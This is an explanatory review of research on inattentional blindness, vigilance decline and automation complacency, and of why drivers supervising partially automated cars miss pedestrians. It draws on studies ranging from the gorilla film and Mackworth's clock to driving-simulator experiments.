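# Inattentional blindness in supervised automated driving: why drivers miss pedestrians

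## What is inattentional blindness, and what is a supervising driver asked to do?

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view because attention is on something else. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock named the effect, and a short film made it famous. Viewers count the passes in a basketball game while a person in a gorilla suit walks among the players, and about half never notice the gorilla. Later studies found the same failure in radiologists reading scans, joggers passing a staged fight and police officers at a traffic stop.

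Partial automation (Level 2) has made the effect a practical worry on the road. A car with partial automation controls its steering and speed, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and intervening. This supervising driver may have nothing to do for long stretches except wait for a mistake. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, only the supervising driver can prevent the collision. Sometimes the driver misses the pedestrian too, and inattentional blindness is one of several possible reasons.

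### From Neisser's films to the gorilla

In 1975 the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser and his colleague Robert Becklen filmed two games separately and used a half-silvered mirror to lay one image over the other. In one game two people tried to slap each other's hands, and in the other three people passed a basketball. Viewers pressed a button for every slap or every pass in one game and ignored the other game. They found this easy even though the games overlapped on the screen. The experimenters also added four odd events, such as the hand-slappers stopping to shake hands. One viewer in 24 mentioned the handshake unprompted, and three more did so when questioned. Half the viewers gave no sign of having seen any of the four events.

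In Neisser's best-known film, a woman with an open umbrella walks through a ball game and is in view for about four seconds. Only six of 28 viewers who were given a counting task reported her, while people who watched without the task always saw her. Neisser's group never published many of these studies in full, and much of what is known about them comes from *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), which revived the method two decades later. It also describes a test of whether viewers saw the woman and then forgot her. Experimenters stopped the film when she was halfway across the court and asked about her at once. If viewers had been forgetting her, more people should have reported her, but only 7% did, compared with 35% of those who watched to the end.

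Mack and Rock used much simpler displays. A cross flashed up for a fifth of a second, and the viewer judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a small extra shape appeared with the cross, and viewers were then asked whether they had seen anything else. About 25% missed the shape when the cross was where they were looking and the shape was just to one side. About 75% missed it when the positions were swapped, so that the shape appeared exactly where they were looking. Memmert (2007), in *I spy with my little eye*, gives a range of 60 to 80% for a familiar, high-contrast shape at the point of gaze. People can therefore look directly at an object without noticing it. Viewers did usually notice their own name, but not if one letter was wrong.

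The gorilla experiment tested the effect in a setting closer to ordinary life. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris filmed two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a ball. Viewers counted one team's passes, either as a single total or with separate counts for bounced and aerial passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players, taking five seconds to cross. Half the viewers saw a film with transparent, superimposed figures, like Neisser's, and half saw an ordinary film of all seven people in the room together.

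Of the 192 viewers whose answers Simons and Chabris analysed, 46% missed the intruder. With the normal film, 33% still missed it, so the effect was not just an artefact of see-through images. The harder counting task raised the miss rate from 36% to 55%. The black gorilla was missed by 73% of viewers who followed the white team and 42% of those who followed the black team.

The often-quoted finding that half of viewers miss the gorilla comes from small groups. In the best-known version, where viewers watched the normal film and kept a simple count of the white team's passes, seven of 12 missed the gorilla. In an extra film, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of 12 still missed it. Studies with far more people have since found the same effect, but the share who miss the object varies with the task, the object and the viewer's instructions.

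The 1999 experiment did not track viewers' eye movements. Many viewers probably looked straight at the intruder, because it repeatedly crossed the path of the ball they were following. Simons later wrote in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla* that some people had looked straight at it.

People can miss an unexpected object even when it signals danger, which the gorilla in the ball game did not. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, Simons and Schlosser (2017) tested trainees and experienced officers at a police academy. Participants approached a parked car to deal with a driver who had run a stop sign, and a handgun lay in full view on the passenger side of the dashboard. Of the 100 trainees, 58% failed to notice the gun, as did a third of the 75 officers, who had an average of 12 years of patrol experience. Experience seems to have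 helped, but it fell far short of removing the problem, even among people trained to look for threats.

### What counts as a case

Psychologists use the term "inattentional blindness" only when a person misses an object that was fully visible and unexpected, and that they would have seen if they had been attending to it. Mack and Rock checked the last condition with a final trial in which viewers ignored the cross and looked for the shape.

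Studies of inattentional blindness most often fail to meet the requirement that the object be unexpected. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers on medical staff who missed things and concluded that most did not clearly show inattentional blindness. A person who knows that something might turn up will reserve a little attention for it, so the task becomes one of divided attention. In one study, people watching an operation lost track of how many swabs were left at the surgical site, but anyone would expect swabs there, so the lapse may not have been inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues say a proper test needs an entirely unexpected object, a main task that people can complete without detecting it, and a direct measure of noticing, either a question or an unambiguous action.

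A surprise-event test presents something unannounced and records whether the person notices or responds. It works only once per person, because after the first surprise participants watch for another. Each participant therefore supplies a single yes or no, so percentages from small studies are imprecise.

Evidence now suggests that people who say they didn't notice an object can still have some awareness of it, although for decades most researchers took a "no" to mean they had none. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people for *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. In the first, which copied Mack and Rock's cross task, 28.6% of viewers said they had noticed nothing unusual when a red line appeared. These viewers were then told there had been a line and asked which side it was on. They were right 63.6% of the time,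 compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or perhaps all of them had a faint impression of the line.

Nartker and colleagues also questioned people whose display had contained no extra object, to separate sensitivity from a reluctance to say yes. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of people who say yes when there was an object, *F* is the share who say yes when there was none, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The lean towards one answer is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where a positive value means a lean towards "no". In the last experiment, *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073, so *d′* was 2.01 and *c* was 0.45. A group with no lean would make the two errors equally often, but here 29% of people denied an object that had been there and only 7% reported one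 that had not.

Some of the people whom earlier studies counted as blind probably saw a trace of the object but said no because they were unsure. "Failed to notice" therefore describes them better than "did not see at all". This may not make pedestrians any safer, because the finding concerns groups answering a prompt after the event, and nobody has shown that a trace too weak to report would make a driver brake. In the two experiments with moving objects, people who said they had noticed nothing still did slightly better than chance on the object's shape and colour, but not on which side it had been, and location is what a driver most needs to know.

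### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). The driver's role changes between Level 2 and Level 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education campaign handout, says that up to Level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands idle, and you must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the car drives, and the human takes over when the system prompts them. At Level 4 the car needs no human to take over, but it works only under limited conditions, as a driverless taxi does.

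The task left to a Level 2 driver is called object and event detection and response. It means detecting, recognising and classifying whatever is on or near the road, preparing to respond, and responding. The vocabulary entry *level 2 driving automation* defines the level as sustained control of steering and speed "with the expectation that" the driver completes this task. Many cars with partial automation detect and brake for pedestrians most of the time, so completing the task means handling the occasions when the car does not, and nothing identifies those occasions to the driver.

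Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a person's role depends on how the designers meant the system to work, not on what the person does, so a driver who stops monitoring the road is still the driver and has the same responsibility. SAE International issued a revised edition in September 2026 that keeps the scale from 0 to 5. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the country needs the driver's full attention at all times.

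*On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes the driver's role as changing from operator to supervisor. An operator who stops paying attention soon notices because the car drifts out of its lane, but a supervisor gets no such warning until the car makes a mistake.

Test operators in prototype self-driving cars do a very similar job, although the standards treat it separately. Their cars aim at Level 4, which should need no human driver, but the technology is unproven, so a person sits behind the wheel ready to take over. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers these operators but excludes Level 2 features, which by design rely on a human to supervise them in real time. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, lists two duties for the operator,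 anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle when one occurs. Both duties also apply to the owner of a car with partial automation.

AVSC (2019) recommends that test operators have three years of driving experience, a clean recent record, classroom and closed-course training, and a written exam, with a second person on board during early testing, whereas a car buyer needs only a licence. AVSC also acknowledges that the operator's job gets harder as the technology improves, because errors become rarer and the operator has to watch longer between them. Psychologists call the decline in detecting rare events over time the vigilance decrement, and it can affect both car owners and professional operators.

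### Three ways to miss a pedestrian

A car with partial automation is travelling at 50 km/h along a shopping street in the early evening. It has already slowed by itself for two people at crossings. Forty metres ahead, a man steps out between parked vans, and this time the car does not slow. It will reach him in a little under three seconds. A driver who reacts within a second and a half and brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 35 metres to stop, so the driver can still narrowly avoid hitting him.

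Suppose the driver is reading a message on the centre screen. She misses the man because she is not looking at the street, and by the time she looks up, the car is too close to stop.

Suppose instead that she is watching the street. A bus ahead is signalling to pull out, and she is working out whether the car will give way to it. The man walks through the middle of her view, and she looks without noticing him. Afterwards she says, sincerely, that he came from nowhere.

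Or she sees him straight away. The car braked for the last two people, so she waits for it to brake for this one. After a second she realises that it will not, but the car has travelled 14 metres in that time. She now needs 49 metres in total to stop, and she had only 40. She saw the hazard but wrongly expected the car to deal with it, an error called an expectation mismatch.

A 1989 flight-simulator study, which Simons and Schlosser recount, produced two of these outcomes among four airline pilots. The pilots practised landings with flight data projected onto the windshield. On one approach, another jet was on the runway when they came out of low cloud. Two never saw it and landed. The other two saw it and tried to abort, but too late. Four pilots are too few to show how common either failure is, but an investigator who knew only how the landings ended might easily have attributed all four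 to the same cause.

Inattentional blindness in the strict sense requires looking at something without noticing it, so a driver who is looking at something else is not blind to the road in this sense. Everyday usage is much looser. Simply Psychology's *Inattentional Blindness in Psychology* lists car crashes in general among the consequences of the effect. The term is also used loosely in the research literature, where Jalal Eddine and colleagues ask whether drivers' habit of looking away from the road under automation is "a manifestation of inattentional blindness".

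Even when a driver is looking at the man and misses him, the term "inattentional blindness" does not fit perfectly. Detecting pedestrians is part of her task, and by the standard of Hults and colleagues, missing an object that belongs to the main task may be a failure to find something rare but expected. Simons, an author of that review, had earlier applied the term to police officers who missed a gun, though watching for weapons is part of their work. These two positions are hard to reconcile fully. A person at a marked crossing outside a school is much more expected than one in the middle of an unlit main road at night, and the term fits better when the pedestrian is less expected.

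Whether a driver looked away or looked at the pedestrian without noticing them matters for prevention. A warning that brings a driver's eyes back to the street can do little for a driver who was already looking there.

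## Why can a driver look towards a pedestrian and not see them?

After a crash, drivers often report that the other person appeared from nowhere. *The illusion of absence* compares such reports to a magic trick in which something seems to arrive out of thin air. Drivers who face blame have a reason to say this, and sometimes it is nearly true, as when a man steps out from between parked vans. In other crashes, the person was in clear view all along. Researchers call these "looked-but-failed-to-see" collisions, and Pammer and Blink (2013), in *Attentional differences in driving judgments for country and city scenes*, consider them a good match for inattentional blindness.

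Eye-tracking experiments suggest that people can miss an unexpected object even when they look at it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (Wulff and Thomas, 2021) describes several in which people with a distracting task looked at or near the object as often as people without one. Something must therefore go wrong after they look. Most of the evidence about what goes wrong comes from people driving manually or judging pictures of roads, not from people supervising an automated system.

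### What the driver is looking for

People can tune their attention to a colour, a shape or a kind of object, and whatever matches gets priority. Psychologists call this an attentional set. It speeds up a search but makes things that don't match easier to miss. In one experiment by Nartker and colleagues, viewers counted how often black or white squares bounced off the sides of a box while an extra shape crossed the display for five seconds. When the shape was the colour they were counting, 29% missed it, compared with 87% when it was the colour they were ignoring. Viewers following the white team were likewise more likely to miss the black gorilla.

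Most and Astur (2007), in *Feature-based attentional set as a cause of traffic accidents*, tested this idea in a driving simulator. At every junction, participants searched for an arrow, yellow for some and blue for others, that told them which way to turn. At one junction, a yellow or blue motorcycle suddenly veered into their path and stopped. According to the British Psychological Society, 36% of drivers hit the motorcycle when its colour differed from that of the arrows, compared with 7% when the colours matched. Drivers in the mismatched group also braked 186 milliseconds later, which at 50 km/h is about 2.6 metres of travel. Drivers' attentional set therefore affected their response even to a hazard as urgent as a motorcycle stopping directly in front of them.

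Real drivers search for hazards, and rarely for a colour, but some pedestrians look more like hazards than others. In *Not All Hazards are Created Equal*, Pammer, Bairnsfather and colleagues (2015) showed people photographs taken from a driver's position, each for a second and a half, and asked whether the scene was safe or unsafe to drive in. One photograph contained something unexpected, and participants then said whether they had seen anything besides the cars, trees and streetlight. Wulff and Thomas report that 10% failed to mention a child running towards the road, and over half failed to mention an adult or child standing close beside the road.

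These people were looking for danger. A child running towards the road matches that description much better than someone standing still, although the running figure may also have been more eye-catching. A standing person is not yet a danger, so missing one barely affects a judgement about whether a photograph looks safe. On a real street, the same person may step off the kerb two seconds later. Drivers can also look again, which viewers of a single still picture cannot, so the percentages do not show how often drivers miss pedestrians on real roads.

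Drivers seem to pay more attention to pedestrians who might step into the road. The Psychonomic Society's *Watch out, driver! More attention paid to pedestrians facing the road* describes three simulator experiments that Noah Britt, Jackie Chau and Hong-Jin Sun published in 2025. Licensed drivers pressed a key to report the position of a roadside pedestrian's arm. They answered faster when the pedestrian faced the road than when the pedestrian faced away, although the direction was irrelevant to the task. The advantage appeared only while they were actively driving, not when the car was stationary. A supervising driver sits in a moving car without driving it, so it is unclear whether they would show the same advantage.

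Finding one hazard can also make it harder to find the next. NC State's *When you spot one driving hazard you may be missing another* (2019) describes research in which Robert Sall and colleagues showed people traffic scenes that sometimes contained two hazards. People were 18% less likely to identify an inconspicuous hazard when the scene contained another one. When the experimenters described the scenes as high-risk, people looked for longer, but the second hazard's presence was associated with a 31% drop instead. A supervising driver who is working out whether a bus will pull out may therefore miss a man walking into the road.

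### How much there is to look at

Visual load is the amount of competing material a driver has to sort through, such as traffic, signs and buildings. In *Compensating for failed attention while driving*, Ericson, Parr and colleagues (2017) tested how it affects drivers' responses to a pedestrian who runs into the road. The analysis covered 156 students, who drove behind other cars in a full-size simulator and counted the lane changes made by either one of two cars or two of four. The roadside was either sparse or crowded with buildings, trees and signs. On the final run, the pedestrian entered the road 22 metres ahead, a second and a half away at the traffic's speed of about 54 km/h.

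Only 46% of the students who followed two cars counted correctly, compared with 91% of those who followed one. Every student still said afterwards that they had seen the pedestrian, but those following two cars took longer to brake, 812 milliseconds on average compared with 765. The difference amounts to about 70 centimetres of travel. Crowded surroundings did not significantly delay braking, but drivers slowed by less there, 3.9 km/h compared with 5.4 km/h in less crowded surroundings.

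Ericson and colleagues conclude that their drivers showed no inattentional blindness. They suggest that the pedestrian was almost impossible to miss because it was directly in the car's path and looked nothing like the vehicles the students were tracking. The perfect score needs some caution, however, because the students answered a direct question about whether a pedestrian had entered the road. No group drove the final run without a pedestrian, so nobody knows how many would have said yes anyway. A driver who noticed the pedestrian only at the bonnet would also have said yes. The answers show that the students knew about the pedestrian by the end of the run, but the braking times are better evidence of when they noticed.

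Pedestrians who stay beside the road are easier to miss. Saryazdi, Bak and Campos tested 32 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 32 aged 65 to 90 for *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults* (2019). The drivers approached two rows of parked vehicles at 80 km/h in a simulator and decided whether their car would fit between them. A bus shelter stood just before the vehicles, and on some runs it held either a person or an advertisement showing the same person. Immediately after some of these runs, the drivers chose which of four pictures showed something they had just passed.

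On the first such test, 38% of drivers chose the wrong picture after passing a person, and 82% did after passing an advertisement. Everyone chose correctly when there were no parked vehicles to judge. A driver who had noticed nothing would still pick the correct picture one time in four by guessing, so 38% wrong answers imply that about half the drivers had not noticed the person. The score for advertisements was no better than guessing. These drivers were concentrating on a difficult part of the road, and the person stood only 14 metres before the parked vehicles.

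Age made less difference than Saryazdi and colleagues expected. Over all four tests, older drivers chose wrongly for 33% of the people they passed and younger drivers for 16%, but the overall age effect was not statistically significant. Younger drivers did adapt faster. On the second test, 14% of them chose wrongly about the person, compared with 53% of older drivers, perhaps because the younger drivers had learned from the first test to watch the roadside. Even on the fourth test, when everyone had good reason to expect a question, 22% of answers about people were wrong.

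### How much there is to think about

A driver can also miss things on a quiet street because their mind is busy. The best-known evidence comes from Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003), in *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*. Twenty students wearing eye trackers drove through a simulated suburb. For half the route, they talked on a hands-free phone about a subject that interested them. Afterwards they took a surprise memory test on 45 billboards: 15 they had passed while only driving, 15 they had passed while talking, and 15 that were new.

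The students looked directly at 66% of the billboards when they were only driving and at 62% when they were also talking, a difference that could easily be chance. They looked at each billboard for about a second in both cases. But they recognised 50% of the billboards they had looked at while only driving, and just 24% of those they had looked at while talking.

A sensible driver might pay no attention to billboards, so the result alone is weak evidence about pedestrians. Another of the experiments measured braking, which matters more. Forty students followed a car that braked 32 times on each drive. In heavy traffic, a phone conversation lengthened their average time to brake from 933 to 1,112 milliseconds, and there were three rear-end collisions with the conversation and none without it. In light traffic, the delay was only 29 milliseconds and not statistically significant. Students also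 left a longer gap to the car in front when they were on the phone, which suggests that they were trying to compensate. In earlier work that Strayer and colleagues describe, listening to the radio or to a recorded book did not impair driving, so the impairment seems to come from taking part in a conversation.

Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026) note in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* that, in visual search generally, people who divide their attention are also more likely to look straight at a target and miss it.

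A recent experiment with pedestrians produced a milder result. Öztürk, Horrobin and colleagues (2025), in *Is drivers’ interaction with pedestrians affected by cognitive load and LED bands?*, put 23 younger and 19 older drivers in a simulator with zebra crossings. During half the drive, participants heard a number every 2.25 seconds and had to repeat the one before it. This barely changed how often they gave way. The estimated chance of giving way to pedestrians standing at a crossing was 99.6% without the task and 98.8% with it. For pedestrians still walking towards the crossing, it was 30% and 38%. Drivers did brake harder during the task, at an average of 1.98 metres per second squared instead of 1.78.

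Drivers might brake harder because they noticed a pedestrian late, or because they noticed in time but were slow to act. Whether they gave way does not measure whether they noticed, either. Participants also had good reason to expect pedestrians, since each drive lasted about 35 minutes and included 32 of them. They got only about 55% of the numbers in the memory task right, and some may have neglected that task when a crossing came up. The experiment suggests that people can maintain their performance on a task they know is coming, but it does not test what happens when a pedestrian is a surprise.

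There is less evidence on mind wandering. Wulff and Thomas describe an experiment in which researchers hung money from a branch over a footpath. Only 6% of the 63 people using a phone noticed it, and only 19% of the 333 other people did. The experimenters suggested that the people who missed the money without using a phone were absorbed in their own thoughts, but nobody checked what they were thinking about, and they were walking, not driving. Drivers' minds may also wander more on familiar routes. Ericson and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers who repeat a journey often enough give it less attention.

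### What the edge of vision can supply

A driver can look towards a pedestrian without looking directly at them. Sharp vision covers only about the central two degrees of the visual field, the width of a thumb at arm's length. The driver sees everything outside that area in less detail, and a driver whose eyes are on the road ahead will often see a pedestrian only there.

The geometry of a collision makes this worse, because a pedestrian on a collision course stays at the same angle from the road ahead. If a car travelling at speed *v* and a pedestrian crossing its path at speed *w* will meet in *t* seconds, the car is *vt* metres from the meeting point and the pedestrian is *wt* metres to the side of it. The angle is given by tan *θ* = *wt*/*vt* = *w*/*v*, which does not depend on *t*. At 50 km/h, with the pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second, it is about six degrees for the whole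 approach. The pedestrian appears larger as the car gets closer, but there is little sideways movement to catch the driver's eye, whereas people on the pavement, whom the car will pass safely, drift outwards in the driver's view.

Mental load seems to make drivers notice less in this outer region. Öztürk and colleagues review studies in which drivers with a demanding mental task kept their gaze nearer the centre of the road, scanned less and were worse at detecting things to the side. Drivers are also worse at detecting objects in peripheral vision when their surroundings are cluttered. A driver who is thinking hard on a busy street therefore looks at the edges less and also notices less there without looking directly.

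Age also matters, but perhaps less on the road than in clinical tests. The "useful field of view" test measures the shortest time a display can appear for a person to identify an object in the middle and locate another at the edge. When distracting shapes were added, the older drivers in the bus-shelter experiment needed 172 milliseconds on average, and the younger drivers needed 42. Yet the older drivers did not recognise significantly fewer of the people and advertisements they passed.

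Some pedestrians are hard to see after dark. In a 2005 on-road study cited by Öztürk and colleagues, drivers identified 94% of pedestrians who wore reflective strips that made their body movements visible, and 34% of those in black. A driver may miss a person in black on an unlit road without any failure of attention, so investigators of night-time crashes first have to establish whether the driver could have seen the person.

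### Why rare hazards are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory search reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared half the time, 16% when one appeared a tenth of the time and 30% when one appeared one time in a hundred. The effect also appears in driving simulators. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) made either motorcycles or buses rare, and drivers were slower to detect the rare vehicle.

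*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested how well drivers detect hazards of all kinds in real dashcam footage. Sixteen licensed drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each contained something that would require a response, such as a pedestrian, an animal or a car braking suddenly. In an earlier test, people had needed only 228 milliseconds on average to be right 80% of the time. The drivers learned after each clip whether they had answered correctly. In one session half the clips contained a hazard, and in the other only 4% did.

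Drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when hazards were more common and 39.7% when they were rare. They also raised fewer false alarms when hazards were rare, 1.4% instead of 8.6%. Their sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well they could tell hazards from ordinary scenes, did not change significantly. Their lean towards answering "no", *c*, rose from 0.24 to 0.99, which means they wanted more evidence before reporting a hazard.

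This is a reasonable way to behave if all mistakes are equally bad. The standard theory of detection gives the lean that keeps the total cost of errors lowest:

*c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)]

Here *p* is the share of scenes with a hazard, *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss. If both errors are equally harmful and half the scenes contain hazards, the best value of *c* is zero. With hazards in 4% of scenes and a *d′* of 2.53, it is about 1.26, so the drivers shifted less than they should have to minimise errors. If a miss is 24 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best value returns to zero. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than touching the brakes unnecessarily, so a value of *c* that suits a button-pressing task could be far too high on a street. But dangerous events on real roads are also far rarer than one in 25, which raises the best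 value.

When Kosovicheva and colleagues made hazards rarer still, the miss rate rose again, from 36.6% when 1 in 10 clips contained a hazard to 56.9% when 1 in 100 did. They warned half of these participants that people overlook rare events and told them to look out for such events, but this made no significant difference. The 56.9% is a rough estimate because each person saw only five hazards in the rarest condition, but misses consistently increased across the experiments as hazards became rarer. In the experiments that gave full feedback, 54 of 64 people missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer.

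Feedback after each clip was important. Without it, drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could be chance. Drivers also get feedback on real roads, mostly that they didn't need to brake. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that a long run of this may make them less willing to respond to a real hazard.

Rarity may make people miss even very dangerous hazards. To test this, Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, asked 48 other drivers to rate how hazardous each clip looked. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but in the main experiment they still missed at least twice as many of these when hazards were rare as when hazards were common. The evidence is weaker than the title implies, because the effect for the most dangerous clips was not statistically significant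 when participants could correct a mistaken key press, or in the experiment with the rarest hazards, where there were very few clips to analyse.

These experiments probably overstate how often drivers miss hazards in some ways and understate it in others. A driver usually has more than a third of a second, can slow down for a person who might step out, and has far more to lose than a participant at a computer. But even in the one-in-a-hundred condition, participants saw about ten hazards an hour, while an ordinary hour of driving usually contains no collision or near-collision. For a supervising driver, the critical event is rarer still, because the car must also fail to brake for the pedestrian. Each time the car brakes correctly, the driver learns again that no action was needed. No dashcam experiment has reproduced that situation, but the rarity of the event and the repeated feedback both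 suggest that drivers would miss more.

The prevalence effect is also not quite inattentional blindness, because participants knew that hazards would appear and had nothing to do but look for them. A driver could therefore watch the street carefully, without distraction, and still miss the one pedestrian who poses a hazard.

### Did they see the pedestrian after all?

Many of these findings depend on what people say afterwards, so they might reflect failures of memory or reporting rather than failures of sight. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe proposed that people see the unexpected object but immediately forget it, which he called inattentional amnesia. One experiment that Wulff and Thomas describe is consistent with this. People could not recognise words they had been ignoring, but those words still helped them complete partly hidden words later. They had processed the ignored words to some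 extent, although this does not show that they were ever aware of them.

But people can still fail to report an unexpected object when they are asked sooner, as the interrupted umbrella film showed. In another study, researchers warned people who had already had surprises to expect more, then questioned them in the middle of a trial. Even then, 13% could not report the unexpected object.

One of the phone experiments tested whether conversation weakens what people take in as well as what they later remember. Thirty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while words flashed up on it for half a second each. Later, the same words and some new ones emerged slowly from behind a mask of dots, and the students named each word as soon as they could. This measures how well they took in a word the first time, without requiring them to remember seeing it. They took 3,252 milliseconds to name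 new words, 3,114 for words from the quiet periods and 3,176 for words from the phone conversation. Having seen a word before therefore saved them 138 milliseconds if it had appeared in a quiet period, but only 76 if it had appeared during the conversation. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it suggests that conversation weakens how well people take in what they are looking at, as well as their later memory of it.

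The other possibility is that people have some awareness of the object but say no when asked. The experiments by Nartker and colleagues support this. To check whether the better-than-chance answers all came from hesitant participants, the researchers repeated the red-line test and asked people how sure they were. Of 1,634 people who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 204 were highly confident, and even they did better than chance when asked which side the line had been on. Their *d′* of 0.34 corresponds to about 60% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

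Nartker and colleagues pooled everyone's answers as if they came from a single "super subject", so their method cannot identify which individuals had seen something. Their findings still make the miss rates in older driving studies less certain.

Some participants who say they did not see the object may have seen it. They may worry that admitting this will look like neglecting the counting task, or that they will have to describe the object. Neither worry would stop a driver from braking, so some people who would deny seeing a pedestrian in a questionnaire might still slow down for one. Saryazdi and colleagues think drivers probably adjust to things they detect without awareness, but their experiment measured only recognition.

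A faint impression of a pedestrian would be of little use to a driver who didn't know where the pedestrian was, and people who missed a moving object could not report its position. A driver who braked for every vague sense of a shape would stop constantly on a busy street, and would soon learn from the false alarms to wait for stronger evidence.

Experiments that measure braking avoid much of the dispute, because they record what drivers did at the time. A mismatched colour, a phone conversation and a second car to track each delayed braking by an average of about 50 to 190 milliseconds. These delays fit the view that inattention often weakens and slows perception without eliminating it. But the averages leave out drivers who never responded. In the experiment by Ericson and colleagues, 17 of the 156 students neither braked nor steered, and all 17 said they had seen the pedestrian.

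## Does watching an automated car wear attention down?

A supervising driver may have to spend an hour or more watching for a rare failure, with almost nothing else to do. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get worse at this kind of watching the longer they do it.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting submarines missed faint echoes, and how long a watch should last. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. A pointer moved around a blank clock face one step a second, and about 12 times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps instead. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. In results published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and got only slightly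 worse after that.

This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In *Underload on the Road*, a review of 20 studies of vigilance in automated driving, McWilliams and Ward (2021) note that in vigilance tasks generally, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then stays level for the next 30 to 90. A decline is more likely when signals are rare, as they are for anyone supervising a good automated car. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 100 km/h, that is once every two and a half to four hours, roughly, compared with an average of once every two and a half minutes for the double jumps Mackworth's watchers had to spot.

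Steering also normally keeps drivers' eyes on the road, because they need to see where the car is going to control it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, describes how automated steering breaks this link between looking and steering for a supervising driver.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. They also ask the operator to check the machine's work, although they installed it because it does the job better than a person. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch something for more than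 about half an hour if very little happens. Operators also lose practice at the skills they need in an emergency, so she thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has worked reliably so far. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on it in 1993. People at a computer did two flying tasks by hand, keeping a marker on target and managing fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the person then had to catch. People caught 82% of these faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. They had little trouble when they had only the gauges to watch, which suggests that they could do the checking but had moved their attention to the manual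 tasks.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that someone with several things to watch should check the reliable ones less often, and will sometimes miss a failure even with an ideal pattern of checking. A missed failure is therefore not enough to prove complacency. There must also be evidence that the person checked less often than the system's record justified. The same standard applies when investigators cite complacency, as they did after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

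Complacency and the vigilance decrement can both affect the same driver. The vigilance decrement develops within a journey, so a rest should help, but complacency develops over many trouble-free journeys and can affect even a rested driver.

Simulator experiments run in 2024 suggest that Parasuraman's result may carry over to cars. Over about two weeks, 45 people each took five 25-minute city drives in a partially automated car. The car handled everything for 22 of them and asked the other 23 to take over five times per drive. Late in the final drive, it failed to slow for a construction barrier and gave no warning, leaving the driver almost six seconds to respond. Drivers who were used to taking over reacted faster. Four of them hit the barrier or came within a second and a half of a collision, compared with eight in the other group. Only three drivers actually collided, one who was used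 to taking over and two who were not. The groups took part several months apart, so they may have differed in other ways, but the barrier was obvious enough that an attentive driver should have avoided it easily.

### Exhausted or bored?

Psychologists explain the vigilance decrement in two main ways. On the overload account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers. On the underload account, the task is so undemanding that people disengage. Their minds may wander, or monotony may make them less alert, a state researchers call passive fatigue.

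The two accounts lead to different predictions about driving. If supervising drivers are overloaded, their performance should be worst and fall fastest where there is most to inspect, such as on a busy street. Shorter spells of supervision and restricting automation to easier roads would then help. If drivers are underloaded, they should do worse on an empty motorway than on a busy street, manual driving should hold their attention better than supervising, and an extra task might help.

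Some of the evidence fits the underload account. Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, studied 20 people during a simulated motorway drive of about 42 minutes. The drivers reported more mind wandering near the end than near the beginning, although their reaction times to tones did not consistently slow. Monotony can also make people sleepy. In a simulator experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles*, well-rested people in a self-driving car reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes, while those who drove manually showed almost none in an hour.

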